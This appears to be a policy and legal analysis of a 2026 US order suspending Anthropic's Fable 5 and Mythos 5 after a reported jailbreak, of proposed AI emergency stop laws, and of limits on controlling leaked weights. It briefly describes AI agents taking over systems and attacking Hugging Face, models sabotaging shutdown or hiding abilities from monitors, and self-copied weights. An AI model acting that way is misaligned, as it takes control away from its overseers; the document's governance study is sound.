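On the public evidence, Amazon's demonstration was minor, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the technique was. Weaker models found the same flaws because the flaws were easy to find. Fable 5 might have found much harder ones if given other code with the same three-word request. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on difficult code and compare the results with those of rival models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

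Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can discover them. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. It would score high on ease of discovery because it consists of three common words. The other two scores would depend on the test that nobody has published.

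The sides also disagree about the refusal, though both accept that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it did not do so before the letter came. Officials say that the discussions lasted hours and that the company lacked seriousness. The source at Anthropic says the company was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The company's later repair partly supports the government, because it shows that Anthropic could block the technique, which Moussouris had said it could not meaningfully do. But Anthropic did not announce the repair until 30 June. If it could not have finished much sooner, switching the model off was the only way to satisfy officials on 12 June.

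A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the Mythos partners a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards offered them little they did not already have. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the wider order and fit the legal grounds better than a jailbreak does. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak, and no public evidence confirms the suspicion.

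Some critics suspected that the June order was politically motivated. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute was still in court in the autumn, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and an unnamed official complained to Axios that Anthropic had consulted a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris. Sacks denied any link. Another official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic's models because no others were as capable as Mythos. The hostility toward Anthropic doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext.

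### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issues a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they do not have to approve these letters and that they did not review the one in Anthropic's case.

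Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model with Mythos's hacking abilities could plausibly count as such a technology. This ground is weaker on procedure, because another part of section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler's answer in July was about is-informed letters in general, so it does not show that the department could skip the process.

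The other ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), in the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the department require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision applies to any item the regulations cover, so it did not matter that the control list had no suitable entry for a whole model. Mayer Brown thinks the two models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for finding such a risk.

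But the letter applied to every country. The department could argue that a spy in Beijing can pose as a customer in Toronto, so a rule limited to China would be easy to evade. This is a good reason to make Anthropic check suspicious accounts, but a weaker reason to bar every Canadian. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

### Is a question to a model an export?

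Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting or transferring something the regulations cover. The department would therefore have had to identify the item and explain how a person who types a question receives it.

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The weights are the most natural candidate for "technology", but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any item that they are necessary to develop, produce or use. The definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that it has done so since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

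Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. If Fable 5 explained how to use a hacking tool that the regulations cover, its answer might be information necessary to use the tool, and the user would certainly have received that answer. This theory could support a rule against dangerous answers, but it is a poor basis for stopping a foreign lawyer from using Fable 5 to summarize a contract. The letter also did not mention answers.

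If the controlled item is the model, the department has to show that a remote user receives it. The user sends and receives text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a "release" must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily enough.

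Three of the bureau's advisory opinions on cloud computing also favor Anthropic. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) sets out what each concluded:

- In 2009, that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that customers produce with it and send abroad.
- In 2011, that such a company therefore does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data.
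- In 2014, that letting people use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of the software.

The 2014 opinion covers the situation closest to that of Fable 5, whose users also run something they never download. The 2009 opinion helps less, because Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer as well as the computing power. All three opinions depend on their particular facts, and the bureau did not intend them as a complete set of rules. But they are still on its website, and companies have relied on them for years. The department would need to explain why using a model differs from using any other cloud software.

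The department's most promising explanation is distillation. A rival can train its own model on the answers it gets from another, so the department could argue that remote access gradually releases the technology. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way.

Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answers should not count as a controlled release just because someone could use them to distill the model. It compares them to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

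The analogy is good but limited, because the exclusion concerns foreign persons inside the United States and so helps the Brazilian engineer in San Francisco more than a customer in Brazil. Distillation is a common business practice, so the risk is more than theoretical. But a distilled model has its own weights, and its developer never learns the original ones. The distillation argument would also make every paid AI service an export, even to a person who asks one question, when the danger comes from customers who ask hundreds of thousands. Requiring a license for very large volumes of questions would fit the argument much better than banning all foreign use.

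Harvard Law Review also considers the exemption for published software a plausible defense for Anthropic, but it looks weaker than the argument about release. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only Anthropic and its hosts could obtain a copy, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. A lawyer using both defenses would have to argue that Anthropic had published the model and that users never received it.

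A bill before Congress would give the Commerce Department the power it claimed. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access by foreign persons to the activities the department can regulate under the 2018 law. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The Senate sponsors said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) that the present law "does not explicitly address remote access". McCormick went further, saying that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when someone abroad uses American chips remotely.

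It is awkward for the department to claim a power that so many House members thought they needed to create, although a pending bill cannot prove what existing law means and this one's sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. If the bill became law, it would remove most of the doubt about release. It covers any foreign person who uses an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would still have to write regulations, and the bill does not specify which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

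Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) is about the department's November rule on foreign data centers. The rule concerns remote use of chips, so it does not settle whether a conversation with a model is an export.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under a separate law on economic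 sanctions. Lutnick had not relied on that law, so this argument mattered only if the government later did.

The government lifted the order a week after the complaint, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules, and a developer that is negotiating for its model's return has good reason not to sue.

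No judge has rejected the department's reading of the law, so it can use the same threat again. S&P Global reports that Kessler made this point to the House committee, saying that developers that ignore the voluntary process in the June executive order now know the bureau can restrict their models.

### Speed, reach and cost

The government can get a model switched off quickly. Anthropic complied about five hours after the letter and about a day after Amazon's first call. That speed would be valuable if someone were using a model to attack power stations. Restoring the model took much longer. The first letter gave no conditions for lifting the order, so customers could not tell whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild their products around something else.

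The order applied to every user because Anthropic and a few cooperative hosts held all the authorized copies. It did not cover rival models that, according to Anthropic, could do what Amazon had demonstrated. If Anthropic is right, the order barely hindered attackers. The evidence about the jailbreak is unpublished, so it is unclear whether the order made anyone safer. It would have prevented a real danger for 18 days if the technique could unlock abilities that no other model had.

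Some of the claimed harm is equally uncertain. The security professionals wrote in their letter that these models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, but also that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders. Most Fable 5 customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which will have been enough for some of them. The clearest harm was to the Mythos 5 partners, who were protecting their own software with a version that Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. They lost access to it for two weeks because of a jailbreak of a different product.

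Foreign partners waited longer than the American organizations exempted on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. The R Street Institute argues that the episode gives other countries a reason to build their own models or find other suppliers. The harm from this is hard to measure, but it could last much longer than the shutdown.

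A narrower order might have avoided much of the damage. Fable 5 already sent some risky requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all coding requests there while it worked on a fix, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Instead, the department required a license for all foreign use, even for harmless tasks.

The courts have not yet decided whether remote use of a model is an export, whether a rule about military intelligence in a few countries can justify a worldwide ban, or whether the department had to give public notice first. Even if the government won on all three, its power would cover only foreign users. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that had already checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept the model running for all Americans, including any who wanted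 to misuse it.

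## Who should hold the power to stop a model, and within what limits?

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law for taking a dangerous AI model off the market. When the Commerce Department ended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to rely on export rules written for other purposes. Members of Congress have since made four proposals that would give the federal government this power directly, and California's outgoing governor has recommended a similar power for the state. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

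### What the law has to specify

A law that lets an official stop a model has to answer eight questions.

- Trigger: how serious and how close must the danger be?
- Proof: how sure must the official be that it exists?
- Evidence: who supplies the facts, and who checks them?
- Scope: does the order cover the whole model, or only some users, uses or versions?
- Notice: does the company get a chance to fix the problem first?
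- Duration: when does the order end if nobody renews it?
- Appeal: who can overrule the official, and how soon?
- Return: what must the company do to get its model back?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic settled the scope but left the company guessing about most of the rest.

The more harm a model might do, the less proof should be required to stop it. Suppose that stopping a model for two weeks would cost its customers $100 million. If the model might do $1 billion in damage, and stopping it would prevent that, then stopping it is worth the cost when the chance of the damage exceeds 10 percent. If the damage might be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

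This is a good reason to let officials act on thin evidence when the possible harm is very large. It also makes abuse easier, because an official can justify almost any order by imagining a big enough disaster. Most emergency powers therefore allow a short order on weak evidence but require stronger evidence for a longer one. The case for stopping a model is also weaker if rival models have the same dangerous ability, because stopping one would prevent little of the damage.

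### Five designs

| Design | Trigger | What the government could do | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict development, internal use or release | Introduced 23 July; summary of a revised version 19 November |
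| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Emergencies such as a loss of control | Shut down or slow a model | Introduced 23 July |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | Block its release | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Stop a model | Outline published 19 November |

The four American proposals belong to a Congress that ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will have to start again.

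Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate the model first, and it can open a dialogue in which the company offers fixes that the Commission then makes binding. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases.

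Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is a more severe measure, but the Commission can ask for it after finding only that it is necessary and appropriate. A restriction has no fixed end date. The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of the power since August.

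The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security decide whether to stop a model, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill mainly covers models that escape human control. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents that companies would have to report, including a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an ability from its monitors.

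Companies would also have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely. This requirement is useful because an order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking this ability and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

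The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with few sales would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Citing Reuters, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

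Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Five days later, Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would require safety plans and incident reports and include "targeted emergency authority", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promise developers due process, but they are still writing the bill. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a phrase like "serious and immediate danger" requires officials to make a judgment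 without specifying what evidence would support it.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed American design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's law, this means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

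The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is looser than it sounds because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" risk and does not require the disaster itself to be close. The secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk today even if nobody expects it to hurt anyone for a year.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination, then a final order, which requires a written finding. The table shows the longest timetable for a company that asks for a hearing.

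| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order ends unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them.

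An order could be limited to certain users or uses, or last only until the developer added a particular safeguard. It would bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer get around it, probably including a cloud host that kept the model running. It would also cover fine-tuned versions of the stopped model and new models trained largely on its answers.

Evidence would come partly from independent verification organizations, auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The largest developers would each have to hire one. An auditor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Employees are another likely source, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical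 Changes* points out that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine if most of that revenue came from the model. The bill also allows up to ten years in prison for willful violations, which executives would probably take more seriously.

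Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Bureau of AI reports that the revision would create an Office of AI Security, guarantee auditors a place inside the companies they check, and allow fines for near misses. Such an office would address one criticism of the July text. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the official who would run the whole system appears only in a one-line definition.

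### The Fable 5 order under each design

Only a few facts about the events of June are undisputed: Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, and the department's order then kept the model unavailable for 18 days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have acted that evening, but he would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and the conditions for ending it, so Anthropic would have known what to fix. The bill requires notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too immediate, but it sets no minimum time. Officials could have argued that the 90 minutes Anthropic says it got were enough.

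It is harder to say whether the facts met the bill's trigger. Nothing made public about Amazon's demonstration suggests a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have argued that other models could find the same flaws, but the bill leaves unclear how much this would have helped. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information does not cover anything that people can get only from other AI models.

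The July bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Fable 5 order ended after 18 days, so no court would have reviewed the facts behind a provisional order of the same length. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have been worse off under the bill, because only the developer could ask for the department's hearing.

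The public might have learned little more than it did, because the secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, so members of both parties could at least have questioned the evidence while the model was still off.

The EU's power applies to the European market, so the Commission could have had Fable 5 withdrawn there while Americans kept using it. Anthropic could have blocked access by country, as companies already do for some services, without checking anyone's nationality, although users can disguise their location. If the Commission had not treated the case as urgent, Anthropic would have had at least two weeks to reply. Repairing and restoring the model took 18 days, so a structured dialogue might have produced the same fix with a much shorter shutdown, or none.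 But if the technique was as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it during those two weeks.

The Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied, because tricking a model into dropping its safeguards does not make it escape control or hide an ability. Much would depend, though, on how officials interpreted "emergency". The Senate's power to block releases might have come too late, since Amazon reported its technique two days after Fable 5 went on sale, so a power that ends at release is not enough. The SAFE AI Act's outline is too general to show whether it would have applied.

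### Which government decides

President Trump has tried to keep the states out of AI regulation. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. The order left the state laws in force, because a president can't repeal them. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt, or override, state law.

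The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that similar duties would continue under federal law.

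Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. The draft also let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration friendly to the company could have taken over a strong case this way and pursued it weakly.

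The July FRONTIER Act displaced fewer state laws, but for longer. It displaced only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its text sets no end date, although Roll Call still described the three-year limit in September. The sponsors explicitly aimed it at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

In September a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. According to Bureau of AI, the November revision of the FRONTIER Act moves toward that approach. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". As Stan described it in September, however, the Senate draft would override state laws.

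A federal minimum works well for tests and reports because a company can comply with every state's rules by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. Stop orders are harder to combine because the strictest state's order might in effect stop a model nationwide. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans. A developer that could not reliably separate Californians from other Americans might do the same if California ordered a stop.

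On 18 November, the California governor's office recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit how far AI systems may improve themselves, according to Bureau of AI. The governor-elect has said he will work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

Even the July FRONTIER Act might not have prevented a California shutdown power. Its clause that makes the federal emergency power exclusive binds only federal officials, and its list of the state rules it displaces does not include emergency orders. A developer would argue that a state order conflicts with the federal system, and courts would have to decide.

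The case for letting US states stop a model rests on the federal government's reluctance to act. Trump has called concerns about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that companies can regulate themselves. If the only officials who can stop a model don't believe in the danger, they are unlikely to use that power. But a governor can also misjudge the evidence, and will usually lack the classified information that federal officials have. A state could reasonably set stricter standards on its own authority, but go to a judge when it wants to stop a model.

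### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

States that bring suits of this kind usually ask for financial penalties and an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An injunction can be much more precise than a shutdown. For example, a judge could let OpenAI keep selling its models but forbid hacking tests until the company had isolated them from the internet. The company can question the state's evidence before the judge decides, and much of the case happens in public.

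The drawback of going to court is that it can be slow. The state filed its suit four months after the attack, and a full trial could take years. Judges can issue temporary orders within days when a danger is urgent, but the state first needs to know about the danger, and California officials read the state's reporting law as not covering the break-in.

A federal law could weaken this route as a side effect. The July FRONTIER Act preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers, so a suit under a consumer protection or negligence rule could continue. If California relied instead on a duty that applies only to AI developers, such as incident reporting, OpenAI could argue that the federal law had displaced that duty.

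### How officials could abuse a strong power

Critics most often cite the supply-chain-risk label the Pentagon gave Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude. The label can exclude a supplier from defense contracts and discourage other contractors from using its products.

The Pentagon argued, with good reason, that a military dependent on a model can't easily let its supplier decide which lawful missions the model may support. But it could have solved this by buying from another company. A supply-chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, not for open disagreements over contract terms.

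The courts have disagreed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The episode shows that a company can get a judge to look at a claim of retaliation within weeks, but it does not prove that officials abused their power.

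The July FRONTIER Act might delay a court challenge to a retaliatory stop order. Its exception for early review covers claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted the law but believed the secretary had used it to punish criticism would be challenging the order itself, and might have to wait for a final order. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that lets courts hear such claims immediately.

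The bill also concentrates power in the commerce secretary, who would issue the order, appoint the under secretary who gives technical advice, and choose the officer who runs the hearing. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. At the hearing, the department would need only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. A president who wanted to favor one developer over another would have to influence only one cabinet member.

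Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" His administration may therefore prefer vague powers to a new law with deadlines and hearings.

Capture is the opposite danger, in which officials or auditors protect the companies they oversee. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires and pays the auditor that is supposed to report it. To offset this incentive, the bill puts an auditor's license at risk if a model the auditor approved turns out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It also largely shields auditors from lawsuits. These rules give auditors a reason to speak up, though a cautious auditor might warn about everything to protect its license.

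### What happens when the power is too weak

A mandatory test has little force if nobody can act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers could also release a model if the center missed its deadline, so a government could weaken the system just by keeping the center short of staff.

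A high threshold can have the same effect. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, observes that the July FRONTIER Act would let officials see a lot but act only on very large events. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. But the secretary could stop the model only if there were a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

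The events before the Hugging Face attack show how this gap could matter. Under the bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, officials would have learned before the attack that agents had taken over an internal system at OpenAI. A short order to pause the company's hacking tests would have had almost no effect on customers, since the agents were not serving any. But officials would have had difficulty showing that a few compromised machines threatened $1 billion in damage, so they might not have been able to use the emergency power.

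A better law would set two thresholds. Officials could pause a particular test or internal use after a model escaped its controls, but would need evidence of a much larger danger to shut down a product that millions of people use. The FRONTIER Act already allows narrow orders, so Congress would only have to lower the threshold for issuing them.

### Testing the protections

Automatic expiry is the most common protection, but 45 days is a long time for an AI model. Open models are thought to trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and 45 days is between a fifth and just over a third of that gap. A final order would extend the total to 135 days, or about four and a half months. By then attackers might have an equally capable open model, in which case the order would mainly keep the stopped model from defenders.

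Early review by a judge would do more. Congress could let the secretary stop a model at once but require a judge's approval to keep it off for more than two weeks. American courts already apply a similar limit in ordinary lawsuits, where a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. Judges can examine classified evidence in private. In the Fable 5 case, the deadline would have fallen on 26 June, while the model was still off, and the department would have had to present its evidence or let the model return.

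A required technical assessment would let a judge check the secretary's reasons against it. That would help answer the likely objection that judges are not experts in AI and may defer to any official who mentions national security. Anthropic says that the government's testers thought well of Fable 5's safeguards. If that is right, an assessment would have exposed the disagreement in June.

The July FRONTIER Act requires an assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published relevant methods. Its emergency section doesn't require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing nothing. Congress should set a deadline for publishing the methods. It could also require the under secretary to sign the assessment and state any disagreement, which would make it harder to overrule the experts quietly.

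The bill's exclusivity clause would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. A developer could sue at once over an order that broke this rule. The clause is meant to stop officials from using another law to avoid the bill's hearings and deadlines.

Whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China would get the models, and did not mention a catastrophe. The department could send the same letter again and argue that the clause does not apply. The clause would not cover the supply-chain label either, since the Pentagon did not claim that Claude might cause a disaster. Officials with a weak case would therefore have more freedom than those with a strong one, who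 would have to follow the procedure.

Congress could close most of this gap by requiring the same finding, time limit and review for any federal order that in practice removes a frontier model from general use, whatever law the official cites. Congress would have to allow ordinary export controls on weights and let the government choose its own suppliers. Under such a rule, the Pentagon could still have stopped buying from Anthropic, but the Commerce Department could not have switched off Fable 5 worldwide with a letter that set no end date and no conditions for the model's return.

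## What can be restricted once copies are outside the developer's control?

Once outsiders hold a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can be sure of stopping every copy. Governments can still make the model harder to find, more expensive to run and legally risky for a business to use. These measures affect law-abiding companies much more than criminals or foreign states.

### Four situations

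| Situation | Who can still act | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on a cloud host under contract | The host | Switch the model off without the host's help |
| Weights published for download | Websites, cloud companies, employers and everyone with a copy | Monitor, repair or withdraw existing copies |
| Stolen weights | Police, intelligence agencies and any cloud company the thief uses | Find out who is using the model, or keep its safeguards on |
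| A model running without anyone's authorization | Whoever owns the computers | Find a customer or partner who can stop it |

A developer keeps the most control over copies that a cloud host holds under contract. Amazon and other hosts removed Fable 5 on the evening of the government's order, but a developer does not have to rely on a host's goodwill. The contract can set how quickly the host must stop running a model, whether it must delete the weights, and how it must prove the deletion.

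A developer that publishes a model's weights does not know who uses the model. Other people modify it and pass it on, often across borders, which makes it difficult to establish who is responsible for any harm. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models exist in versions with the safeguards disabled. Deleting the original file does not remove these versions.

A thief who wants exclusive use of a model has a reason not to share it, so police who find the servers early might still seize every stolen copy. They could not do this if a foreign intelligence service kept the weights in its own data center. If the thief posts the weights online, the situation is much like ordinary publication, except that websites have no lawful reason to keep the file.

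A model could run without anyone's authorization if an AI agent copied its own weights to outside computers. The published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in do not suggest that this happened there. The agents ran code on other companies' machines, but OpenAI could still cut them off by shutting down the models on its own machines. If the weights had been copied out, OpenAI would have needed the owner of each machine running a copy to notice it and remove it.

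### Removing a model from hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few large websites. A site can delete a file within minutes, and governments can order sites that operate in their territory to do so. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that bad actors would have to get banned weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can apply to all of these companies.

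This is probably true of beginners. But people who already have the file can send it to others directly, and operators of foreign websites can ignore an American order. A site can automatically block exact copies of a banned file, but a small modification produces a file that no longer matches the banned one. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

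An order also has to come quickly. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of about 100,000 downloads a day, people would have downloaded a model some 700,000 times before an order issued a week after its release. (The number of people is smaller, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.)

### Duties on cloud companies and chip makers

Large models are expensive to run, which gives governments another way to restrict their use. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 of them. At the 2025 price given earlier, buying these chips would cost almost $800,000. Renting them at $4 an hour each would cost $100 an hour, so a criminal group with little money would probably use a cloud company.

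A law could require cloud companies to identify their customers and refuse to run certain models. According to the California State Assembly, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. A ban on running a model would be harder to enforce, because a customer who needs 25 chips to run one attracts much less attention than a customer who needs thousands to train one.

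The cloud company would also have to find out which model a customer was running. It knows this when it offers a ready-made model, but if it only rents out the machine, it may have to inspect the customer's files. Honest customers would object to an inspection, and anyone hiding a model could encrypt the files. A customer can also move to a cloud company in another country.

Chip makers could build controls into future chips to limit what they run, but these would not affect chips already sold. Such controls could not restrict small models, because a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

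### What Italy's order did to DeepSeek

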